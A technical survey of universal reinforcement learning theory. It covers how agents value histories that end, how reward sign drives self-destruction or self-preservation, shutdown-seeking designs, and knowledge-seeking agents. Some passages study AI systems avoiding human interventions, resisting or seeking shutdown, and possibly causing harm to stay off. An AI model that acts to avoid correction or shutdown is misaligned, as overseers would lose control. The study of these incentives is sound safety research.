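Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read it as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts. It also can't act any more, because a policy chooses an action only after a percept. On this reading, the agent assigns probability 0.2 to dying before it sees either light.

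Wyeth and Hutter propose reading the missing 0.2 of probability as ignorance. On this reading, some programs have stopped making predictions but the world goes on, so the true probability of green could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. The set of all probability distributions that fit the stated probabilities is called a credal set. Another option, Solomonoff normalisation, leaves out the programs that have stopped and scales up the other predictions, which gives 0.75 for green and 0.25 for red.

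Wyeth writes in *AIXI with general utility functions* that nobody has sufficiently justified interpreting the end of a history as the agent's death. A program may stop after percepts that have nothing to do with danger, and a model of a robot's destruction need not stop, since it could predict blank sensor readings forever.

If the missing probability is ignorance, the agent needs a rule for acting on a whole set of distributions. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, provides a pessimistic one. For a utility that is never negative, it is

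$$C_\nu(u)=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db=\min_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_p[u],$$

where $p$ ranges over the credal set. The agent considers every way of filling in the missing probability and assumes the worst. Wyeth and Hutter prove a lemma that makes this easier to calculate. Each history that stops gets the lowest utility of any infinite history that begins the same way, and the agent then takes an ordinary average.

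Suppose green leads to a utility of 3 and red to a utility of 1. The worst case assigns all the missing probability to red, so the Choquet value is $0.6\times3+0.4\times1=2.2$. The integral also gives $1+2\times0.6=2.2$, because a utility of at least 1 is certain and a utility above 1 has a guaranteed probability of 0.6. Treating the missing probability as a death worth 0 gives $0.6\times3+0.2\times1=2.0$, and normalising the probabilities gives $0.75\times3+0.25\times1=2.5$.

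### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter use a "perilous" environment to show how the usual value function treats histories that end. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $k$ has weight $2^{-k}$, so the weights add up to 1.

The safe policy always takes action 1 and is worth $1/2+1/4+1/8+\ldots=1$. The risky policy always takes action 2. To collect its $k$th reward, the agent must survive $k$ times, which has probability $2^{-k}$. Under the death reading, with nothing more to come after the end, the risky policy is worth

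$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}2^{-k}\times2\times2^{-k}=2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\ldots\right)=\tfrac23 .$$

The agent therefore prefers the safe policy.

The missing probability can also be treated as ignorance about how the history continues. The history stops after $t$ rewards with probability $2^{-(t+1)}$, and by then the agent has collected $2-2^{1-t}$. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. This adds $2^{-t}$, which brings the total to $2-2^{-t}$.

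| Rewards before the stop | Probability | Collected so far | With the worst continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 | 1.875 |

The Choquet value of the risky policy is the average of the last column over all possible stops:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}2^{-(t+1)}\left(2-2^{-t}\right)=2-\tfrac23=\tfrac43 .$$

The safe policy has no missing probability, so its value is still 1 and the ranking reverses. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the Choquet value here exceeds 2/3, but the exact value can be calculated from their lemma.

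The pessimistic rule favours the dangerous action because it assumes the worst continuation of the history but doesn't consider death, and every continuation in this environment gives a reward of at least 1 per step. If the missing probability is death, the agent will average 2/3 when it could have had 1. If it is only a gap in the agent's model, an agent that treats it as death gives up at least 1/3.

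Whether the agent takes the risk can also depend on which rewards the designer lists as possible in the percept format. If the list included 0, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0, the worst continuation would give no reward and the risky policy's value would fall back to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value always equals the usual one when 0 is on the list and no possible reward is negative.

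### Pessimism and computability

Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a well-justified way of normalising, and don't claim that ignorance calls for pessimism. Normalising would make the risky policy worth 2, since the agent would then expect never to stop. However, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. The best-known such axioms, published by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1989, include a dislike of uncertainty, so someone who doesn't share that dislike need not accept the rule.

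Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the utility is continuous and both the utility and the agent's predictions are lower semicomputable. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it through estimates that never decrease. Under the death reading, the value generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative.

A weaker property, limit computability, is enough for choosing nearly optimal actions. A quantity is limit computable if a program's successive guesses converge to it, even if they go up and down and nobody can tell when they are close. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not limit computable with its original infinite-horizon value function, which counts only rewards in histories that continue for ever. An agent with that function would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros for ever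 over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the history. Leike and Hutter instead use a value function that also counts rewards received before the history ends. With this function, a limit-computable policy can come within any fixed margin of the best value. Leike proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that two knowledge-seeking agents also have limit-computable, nearly optimal policies when their horizon is finite.

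### When rewards fall below zero

Martin and colleagues prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, semimeasure loss is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. This 0 doesn't have to be put into the model, because histories that have stopped add nothing more to the sum.

When a history can end, adding the same constant to every reward can reverse an agent's preferences, though it normally leaves them unchanged. The reversal is possible because the constant is not added to the 0 implicitly assigned after the end. Suppose an agent can either work for a reward of 0.5 at every step, which is worth 0.5, or press a button that ends the history, which is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, working is worth −0.5 and the button is still worth 0, so the agent presses it.

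Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to end the history, provided some other action has positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Ending the history is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

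The perilous environment shows the same effect when death is only a risk:

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Safe policy | Risky policy, death reading | Risky policy, Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 10 | 3.67 | 10.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

Under the death reading, the agent switches from the safe policy to the risky one between the second and third rows. The Choquet value of the risky policy is 1/3 above the safe policy's value in every row. An agent that uses the Choquet value can be reckless, as the first two rows show, but it never gains from the ending of a history itself, because it values a stopped history no more than its worst possible continuation.

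A designer should therefore assign a utility to ended histories and adjust it whenever the other rewards change. Wyeth and Hutter's general agent allows this, since its utility function covers both finite and infinite histories. But continuity then requires the utility of stopping very late to approach the utility of never stopping. A discounted penalty for dying satisfies this condition, but a fixed penalty, the same at step 10 as at step one million, does not.

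Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest exploiting the effect. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself until it was far more intelligent than people. Designers would not have to specify a danger threshold that the agent might learn to evade. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that such an agent is not very useful, because it shuts down at the first opportunity.

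Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to get useful work out of an AI whose first goal is to be shut down. Its designers would make shutdown hard to achieve and give it a second goal to pursue if it failed. A system of the expected ability would then work on the second goal, while an unexpectedly powerful one would switch itself off. Conitzer warns that the system must not destroy the world to stop itself, or first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. Assigning a utility of 0 to every ended history does not prevent this, because a clean shutdown and a catastrophe have the same utility if no percept follows.

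### What a survivor learns

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience, and it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts with equal weight on two hypotheses that make the same predictions, except that one gives a 10% chance of dying at each step and the other gives none. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 44 steps, that hypothesis has a weight of just under 1%, and the agent puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 0.1%. If the risky hypothesis is true, the chance is still 10%, and only about one agent in a hundred survives that long.

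Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero, whether or not the environment is safe. The agent can still consider other actions dangerous. In their example, one action is harmless and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless. It loses its caution only about risks that it has taken and survived. A designer who relies on non-negative rewards to keep an agent away from danger should therefore expect that protection to weaken each time the agent survives a risk. These results also assume that death ends the agent's percepts but leaves its program untouched, which poorly describes a machine whose code can be changed.

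### The hidden zero in trained systems

Practical learners that don't use semimeasures or universal mixtures have the same problem. In imitation learning, a system learns from demonstrations, often by inferring a reward function from them. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that common methods implicitly assign a reward of 0 to the state at the end of an episode. If the inferred rewards are always positive, the learner tries to prolong the episode, even when the task is to finish something. If they are always negative, it tries to end the episode as soon as possible.

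This bias can also make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes two versions of a task in which the learner can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version, so a researcher who ran only the −1 version might conclude that it had learned the task.

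*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) replaces the implicit zero reward with an explicit reward for the end state, learned from the demonstrations. This is a practical way to specify what an ended history is worth. The method can still fail if an episode can end in several ways and only some count as success, because a large reward for having stopped may hide the difference.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a case in which a human expert could end an episode by stopping a trained policy that was about to go wrong. The researchers set the reward for these interventions to zero, but the policy still learned to avoid them above all else, and its success rate at the task collapsed. It avoided being stopped because a stop removed all the other rewards it could have collected later. The solution was to treat a stop as a break in the record, so that the learning target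 still includes the estimated value $V(s')$ of the state that follows. With a penalty $e$ for an intervention, the target changes from $-e$ to $-e+\gamma V(s')$. The policy then receives the penalty the designer chose without also losing the later rewards.

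## Knowledge as the goal: entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents

An agent can also compute its utility from its own beliefs. Laurent Orseau proposed such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) because AIXI relies on rewards that a "teacher" has to define. Orseau places the agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which only makes predictions, by averaging over all programs. The agent predicts as AIXI does, but its goal is to explore its world completely. Because it values only exploring, it faces no conflict between exploring and exploiting.

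### Utility from improbable histories

Let $\xi(h)$ be the probability that the agent's mixture gave, at the outset, to the percepts in history $h$, given the actions in $h$. Orseau's agent has the utility

$$u(h)=-\xi(h),$$

so it prefers histories that it considered improbable. The general scheme comes from Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. At time $t$, the value of a history is

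$$v_t(h)=\omega(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a v_t(ha),$$

where $|h|$ is the length of the history and $v_t(ha)$ averages over the percepts that might follow action $a$. The horizon function $\omega$ determines which future histories count. One simple choice gives weight 1 to the history exactly ten steps ahead and weight 0 to every other.

In a deterministic world, the same actions always produce the same percepts. Each hypothesis then gives a history probability 1 or 0, and $\xi(h)$ is the total starting weight of the hypotheses that $h$ has not ruled out. The agent maximises its utility by ruling out hypotheses with as much total weight as possible.

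Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely. One action rules out two of them whatever the outcome, leaving a total weight of 0.5. Another separates one hypothesis from the other three, leaving a weight of 0.25 with probability 1/4 or 0.75 with probability 3/4, an average of 0.625. The agent takes the first action because it leaves less weight on average.

For an agent that looks one step ahead, a short argument shows why this strategy eventually finds everything there is to find. Let the possible percepts after some action have probabilities $p_1,p_2,\ldots$ under the agent's current beliefs. The agent expects the action to rule out a fraction $1-\sum_i p_i^2$ of the surviving weight. If the percept that actually occurs had probability $p$, the fraction ruled out is $1-p$, and

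$$1-\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;1-p^2\;=\;(1+p)(1-p)\;\le\;2(1-p).$$

An action expected to rule out a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the surviving weight therefore always rules out at least $\varepsilon/2$. The surviving weight can never fall below the weight of the true hypothesis, so the agent can take such actions only a limited number of times. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the agent can take at most 65 actions that are each expected to rule out 20%.

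The agent might still overlook an action because it underestimates how much the action would rule out, but only by a factor of at most $1/w(\mu)$. The true hypothesis never has less than its starting weight $w(\mu)$, so the mixture gives the true percept at least that probability. If an action would in fact rule out a fraction $d$, the agent therefore expects it to rule out at least $w(\mu)\,d$. Once this expected amount is close to zero for every action, the amount that any action would actually rule out is also close to zero.

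Orseau proves that the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. This means that the agent's value, measured by its own utility, converges with certainty to the best value available from its position. AIXI has no such guarantee for reward.

### Two kinds of entropy

Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, the journal version of the work, also covers a variant with utility $-\log_2\xi(h)$. For a single percept $e$, the expected utilities of the two agents are

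$$-\sum_e \xi(e)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sum_e\xi(e)\log_2\xi(e).$$

The second expression is the entropy of the agent's predictions. Researchers call this version Shannon-KSA, after Claude Shannon, and the original version Square-KSA. Both are entropy-seeking agents.

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA differ most on rare events. Square-KSA assigns nearly the same utility to a percept with probability one in a thousand (−0.001) as to one with probability one in a million (−0.000001). Shannon-KSA assigns them about 10 and 20 bits, and its utility grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

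Entropy-seeking agents fail in noisy environments. When hypotheses can be probabilistic, a percept may be improbable because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis is random. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the mixture $\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$ combines these two sources of uncertainty, and entropy-seeking agents value both. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television screen forever.

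### Expected information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced improbability with information gain. Their agent, KL-KSA, is the information-seeking agent. It values a percept by how far the percept moves its beliefs:

$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}.$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ before the percept $e$, and $w(\nu\mid e)$ is its weight afterwards. Expected information gain is much older than the agent. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) credits it to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and David MacKay in 1992, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) cites a knowledge-seeking learner from 1995. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) applies the same divergence to the parameters of a learned model.

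Before acting, the agent averages the gain over the percepts that its mixture predicts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_e\xi(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}.$$

Bayes' rule simplifies this in two places. Inside the logarithm, $w(\nu\mid e)/w(\nu)$ equals $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. Outside it, $\xi(e)\,w(\nu\mid e)$ equals $w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$. After both substitutions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

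The expected information gain is the average distance between each hypothesis's predictions and the agent's overall prediction. An action is more informative the more the hypotheses disagree about its outcome. If they all assign the same probabilities to the outcomes, the gain is zero, even if the outcome is random.

Splitting the logarithm gives a third form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu).$$

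Shannon-KSA maximises the first term, and the second is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the true environment. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, so for a single step Shannon-KSA and the information-seeking agent have the same objective.

Aslanides defines the gain slightly differently, as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions have the same average but can differ for a single percept. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to a lever being generous, which means it pays 80% of the time, and 0.1 to it being stingy, which means it pays 20% of the time. If the lever doesn't pay, the agent's confidence in "generous" falls to 0.69. The first definition gives a gain of 0.24 bits because the agent's beliefs have moved, while Aslanides's gives −0.42 bits because the agent has become less certain. Averaged over both results, each definition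 gives 0.10 bits, so an agent that maximises expected gain plans the same way under either.

### A die, a perfect test and an unreliable test

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely and can choose between three actions. Action A reveals which hypothesis is true. Action B rolls a die that the agent knows is fair and unrelated to either hypothesis. Action C is a test that indicates the true hypothesis 90% of the time.

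| Action | Entropy of the result | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: perfect test | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| B: fair die | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 0 |
| C: 90% reliable test | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Shannon-KSA rolls the die, while the information-seeking agent takes the perfect test. Square-KSA also rolls the die (action B), since its expected utility is −0.17 for that action and −0.5 for each of the other two.

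Removing the die doesn't eliminate the entropy-seeking agent's preference for noise. Over one step, the agent is indifferent between the two tests because each has two equally likely results. Over two steps, it prefers the unreliable test, C, because the test's errors add entropy to the results. Running C twice produces a sequence of results with 1.68 bits of entropy, compared with 1.47 bits for A followed by C and 1 bit for A twice.

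The information-seeking agent expects to gain 0.53 bits from the first run of C but only 0.21 more from the second, because the second result often just repeats the first. It expects to learn less from both runs together than from a single run of the perfect test.

Neither agent has to be greedy. An information-seeking agent may walk down an empty corridor, learning nothing on the way, if it expects to gain several bits of information in the room at the end. It does so only if its planning horizon extends to the room.

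### The limit on total information

The formula for expected gain also applies when $e$ is a long sequence of percepts, and it then limits what the agent can ever learn. The mixture includes every hypothesis with its weight, so it gives any sequence at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. The ratio $\nu/\xi$ is therefore never more than $1/w(\nu)$, and $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$ is never more than $\log_2(1/w(\nu))$. Averaging over the hypotheses gives

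$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total gain}]\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}=\mathrm{Ent}(w).$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior. An agent that starts with two equally likely hypotheses has one bit to learn, and no number of experiments can be worth more than that to it. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it has ten bits to learn.

A reward-maximising agent can collect reward for as long as it exists, but an information-seeking agent whose prior has finite entropy eventually runs out of things to learn. If it has ten bits to learn, it can expect to take at most 100 steps that each promise a tenth of a bit or more. After that, it is nearly indifferent between all its actions, and what it does depends on tie-breaking, planning errors or any other objective its designer included. A designer who wants the agent to keep providing a service therefore needs to give it another objective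 as well.

The bound sets no finite limit on total expected information gain under AIXI's prior, because the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ over all computable environments have infinite entropy. The expected gain at each step still can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible percepts, so a discount or a finite lifetime keeps the agent's value finite. Another limit depends on the true environment. If its shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the expected divergence between its percept probabilities and the agent's predictions adds up to at most 1,000 bits along the path the agent takes, however long the agent lives.

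### What the information-seeking agent learns and avoids

Orseau and his co-authors prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI need not do. The difference follows from the formula for expected gain. If no plan within the agent's horizon is expected to yield more information, then every term $w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$ must be close to zero for every such plan, including the term for the true environment. The weight of the true environment almost surely doesn't approach zero, so the mixture's predictions must match those of the true environment for all those plans, whether or not the agent carries them out.

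The agent can learn to predict well without ever ruling out all but one hypothesis about its world. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Until Tuesday, no observation can distinguish it from the hypothesis that emeralds stay green, and a similar hypothesis exists for every later date.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent doesn't treat noise as information once it has learned what is noise. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and the agent considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first toss then has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. After a hundred tosses, the expected gain from the next one is less than 0.01 bits, although its result is about as hard to predict as ever. The agent therefore stops seeking tosses once it has learned the bias, whereas Shannon-KSA keeps seeking them.

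The third property is that the agent avoids inescapable traps, because it can learn nothing more once it is inside one. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions whose answers give one bit each, and answering one of them requires stepping into a pit, after which the agent observes nothing more. The agent learns one bit if it steps in first and ten if it leaves the pit until last, so a patient agent answers the other nine questions first. It then steps in, because the pit still offers one bit and staying outside offers none. The agent preserves itself only while it has more to learn elsewhere.

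### Seeking predictions instead of knowledge

Seeking knowledge is different from trying to predict well, though the two are easy to confuse. A prediction-seeking agent with utility $\log_2\xi(h)$ has the opposite goal to Shannon-KSA. It prefers histories it could foresee, so its ideal environment is one where nothing happens.

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau describes how such an agent might jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does. Its predictions would be perfect from then on, but it would learn nothing more about the rest of the world. The information-seeking agent assigns no value to being in the trap, because a percept it is certain of can't change its beliefs.

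| Situation | Prediction-seeking | Shannon-KSA | Information-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room with nothing in it | 0 bits (the maximum) | 0 bits (the minimum) | 0 bits (the minimum) |
| A fair die | −2.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 0 bits (the minimum) |
| A perfect test of two hypotheses | −1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For the same reason, an information-seeking agent has little incentive to use a delusion box, a hypothetical device that would let it rewrite its own observations. The agent learns nothing from a percept that it has arranged itself and can already predict.

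Orseau also expects the 2013 agent to spread its attention more evenly than the 2011 agent, even in deterministic worlds. He thinks it would leave a source of information for a while, explore elsewhere and return later, but he presents this as an impression, not a theorem.

### Computability and a failure case

For a finite horizon, Shannon-KSA and the information-seeking agent both have nearly optimal policies that are limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also considers exactly optimal policies, which are harder to compute. If two actions have nearly equal values, a program's guess about which is better may keep changing, and no finite amount of computing reveals whether the values are equal. Leike and Hutter show that an exactly optimal policy is at most one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks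 problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary computation. To approach such a policy through successive guesses, a program would need an oracle that identifies which programs halt. They leave open whether a better bound exists and expect that it doesn't.

They also found a case in which Shannon-KSA fails to seek knowledge even though nothing in the world is noisy in the usual sense. The cause is semimeasure loss, the probability that a hypothesis leaves unassigned. In their example, two environments are equally likely. After action $\alpha$, the first environment returns percept 0 with probability 0.1 and the second returns percept 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise the history ends. After action $\beta$, both environments return percept 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise the history ends.

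Only $\alpha$ can tell the environments apart. But the mixture gives each of its two percepts a probability of 0.05, so its entropy term is

$$-2\times0.05\log_2 0.05\approx0.432,$$

while $\beta$ gets $-0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5$. The agent prefers $\beta$, from which it can learn nothing. It has mistaken the chance that the history ends for something worth knowing.

Leike and Hutter's remedy is to normalise the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Action $\alpha$ then has two equally likely percepts and is worth 1 bit, while $\beta$ has one certain percept and is worth 0. The agent now makes the informative choice, but it ignores the missing probability. If that probability stands for death, $\alpha$ kills the agent 90% of the time and $\beta$ only 50% of the time. An agent using the information-seeking formula chooses $\alpha$ even without normalisation, because $\alpha$ is worth 0.1 bits and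 $\beta$ is worth 0. Unlike the normalised value of 1 bit, the 0.1 bits reflect how unlikely the agent is to receive the answer.

### Knowledge-seekers in a small maze

Aslanides ran all three agents in the AIXIjs software. The world was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, with one dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. An agent could sense only whether the four neighbouring tiles were walls, and could tell the dispenser from an empty tile only by its rewards. Each agent planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures per decision, and each run lasted 200 steps.

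The agents used one of two models of the world. With the location model, an agent knew the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was. With the Dirichlet model, it had separate beliefs about every tile, so it learned nothing about the other tiles from finding a dispenser on one. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited by the end of a run, averaged over 50 runs, with the standard deviation.

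| Agent | Location model | Dirichlet model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The information-seeking agent came first with both models, but the left-hand column is weak evidence for its objective. With the location model, an agent can learn only where the dispenser is, which is at most 6.6 bits of information. Once the information-seeking agent found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so no action had any value and it wandered at random. Some of its extra tiles came from this wandering. Its lead over Square-KSA is also only a little over twice the lead's standard error. The entropy-seeking agents stopped at the dispenser, because its irregular payouts were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze.

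The results in the Dirichlet column are much more convincing. The information-seeking agent could still learn from every unvisited tile, and it had seen over 90% of the maze after 100 steps. In a run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the agent came across the dispenser at step 36 and kept exploring. It also kept learning from tiles it had already visited, since each further visit made its estimate for that tile a little more precise.

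Square-KSA's lead over Shannon-KSA probably comes more from planning than from the difference between their goals. The planning algorithm needs upper and lower bounds on an agent's utility. Square-KSA's utilities lie between −1 and 0, but Shannon-KSA's have no upper bound, so Aslanides had to pick one. After $v$ visits to an empty tile, the agent's model gives a payout there a probability of at most $1/(v+2)$. Such a payout would be worth at least $\log_2(v+2)$ bits, or 6 bits after 62 visits. If the upper bound is set too low, Shannon-KSA pursues these payouts even as they become less likely.

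In a separate experiment, a noise source beside the starting tile produced so many equally likely percepts that each was less probable than any percept in the maze. Both entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch it, while the information-seeking agent explored as usual.

With the location model, the entropy-seeking agents also earned more reward than a Bayesian agent designed to maximise reward. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-maximiser did so badly. Giving its planner more than three times as many simulated futures made little difference, and a software error seemed unlikely because the agents differed by a single line of code.

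The entropy-seeking agents did well because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward. A dispenser that gives reward 75% of the time has an entropy of 0.81 bits per step, and one that always gives reward has none. Given a choice between a dispenser that gives reward 95% of the time and one that gives it 50% of the time, Shannon-KSA would eventually settle on the second. Its good score is therefore not evidence that its goal matches the designer's.

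Information-seeking also takes more computation. At every simulated step, the agent must compute the entropy of its beliefs over all hypotheses, as well as updating each one. Aslanides calculates that with an explicit list of hypotheses, worst-case planning time grows with the square of the list's length.

### Knowledge relative to a prior

Aslanides describes knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", which is a large exception. In the maze experiments, the same agent with the same objective visited 77% of the tiles under one model and 99% under the other. Any agent that starts out nearly certain has little knowledge left to gain by its own measure, even if its beliefs are false.

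This dependence gives designers some control. If an agent's hypotheses differ only about which of several drugs works, the agent values only evidence about the drugs. If they also differ about how the laboratory's lights flicker, it will seek information about the lights too. Designers can also use information-seeking as a temporary means to another end, as in BayesExp, an agent that maximises reward and explores in bursts.

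With a broad prior, the measure doesn't account for how important information is. Learning whether a drug works might be worth one bit, and so might learning the colour of a pebble if two colours are equally likely. If examining a thousand pebbles took as long as testing the drug, the agent would examine the pebbles first. Wyeth and Hutter count Orseau's entropy-seeking agents among the special cases of their general history utilities, and a history utility could give some questions more weight than others. But the designer would then have to specify which knowledge matters, and Orseau's agent would no longer be independent of a teacher, which was its original purpose.

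## Information gain as a means to reward

A reward-maximising agent may need to seek information as a means to reward, because the policy with the highest expected reward under its beliefs can stop exploring without having found a much better option. Agents such as BayesExp and Inq, whose final goal is reward, seek information when there is enough of it to gain and seek reward the rest of the time.

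### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its Bayesian mixture. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes such an agent choosing between two levers. The safe lever always pays 0.5. The uncertain lever either never pays or pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and each starting step $i=0,1,2,\ldots$ a probability of $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$, so it gives a probability of 1/4 to the lever paying from the start.

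With a discount factor of 0.9, always pulling the safe lever is worth 0.5. The agent could instead try the uncertain lever once at step 0, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise return to the safe lever for good. That plan is worth

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

so the agent explores.

Now suppose the agent pulls the uncertain lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The result rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the lever will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another pull is worth at most

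$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.9\times0.5+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. Waiting doesn't help, because the safe lever provides no evidence about the other one and the probability stays at 1/103. The agent never tries again. If the lever starts paying at step 200, the agent collects half the available reward for ever.

The failure that ends exploration can come much earlier. A failed pull loses 0.05 and a successful one gains at most 0.5, so a pull is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 1/11. After a failure at step $k$, the chance that the lever will ever give a reward is $1/(k+3)$, so a single failure at step 8 or later ends exploration. A higher discount factor only postpones this point, to step 98 for a factor of 0.99.

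The agent is right to stop exploring, given its beliefs. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable because exploring can be dangerous. But whether the agent's caution is justified depends on how good its prior is.

### Priors that lock an agent in

Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails to approach optimal behaviour in some computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky or malicious choice of prior can make AIXI fail badly. For any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull lever A", they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow $\pi$.

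The construction uses an environment that behaves exactly like the agent's original mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of $1/2$ and the original mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. While the agent follows $\pi$, both predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. A deviation can bring reward only under the original mixture, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent therefore sticks to $\pi$ whenever the expected value of $\pi$ under the original mixture is more than $\varepsilon$.

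With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the threat has 99% of the weight. An agent that expects a reward of 0.1 per step from lever A will never find out that lever B gives 0.9. Yet the dogmatic prior gives every computable environment some weight, just as AIXI's usual prior does. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction to lists of environments that don't contain the mixture, by pairing each environment with a heavily weighted copy that punishes deviation.

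A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. It uses a programming language in which every program begins with $m$ random bits that scramble the agent's first $m$ actions. Every sequence of actions is then equally likely to turn into any other, so the agent considers all its actions equally good, and its behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

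Pure prediction avoids this problem because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. Changing the programming language alters the number of errors it makes by at most a constant. An agent has to act to get evidence, and a bad prior can stop it from ever taking the action that would correct the prior.

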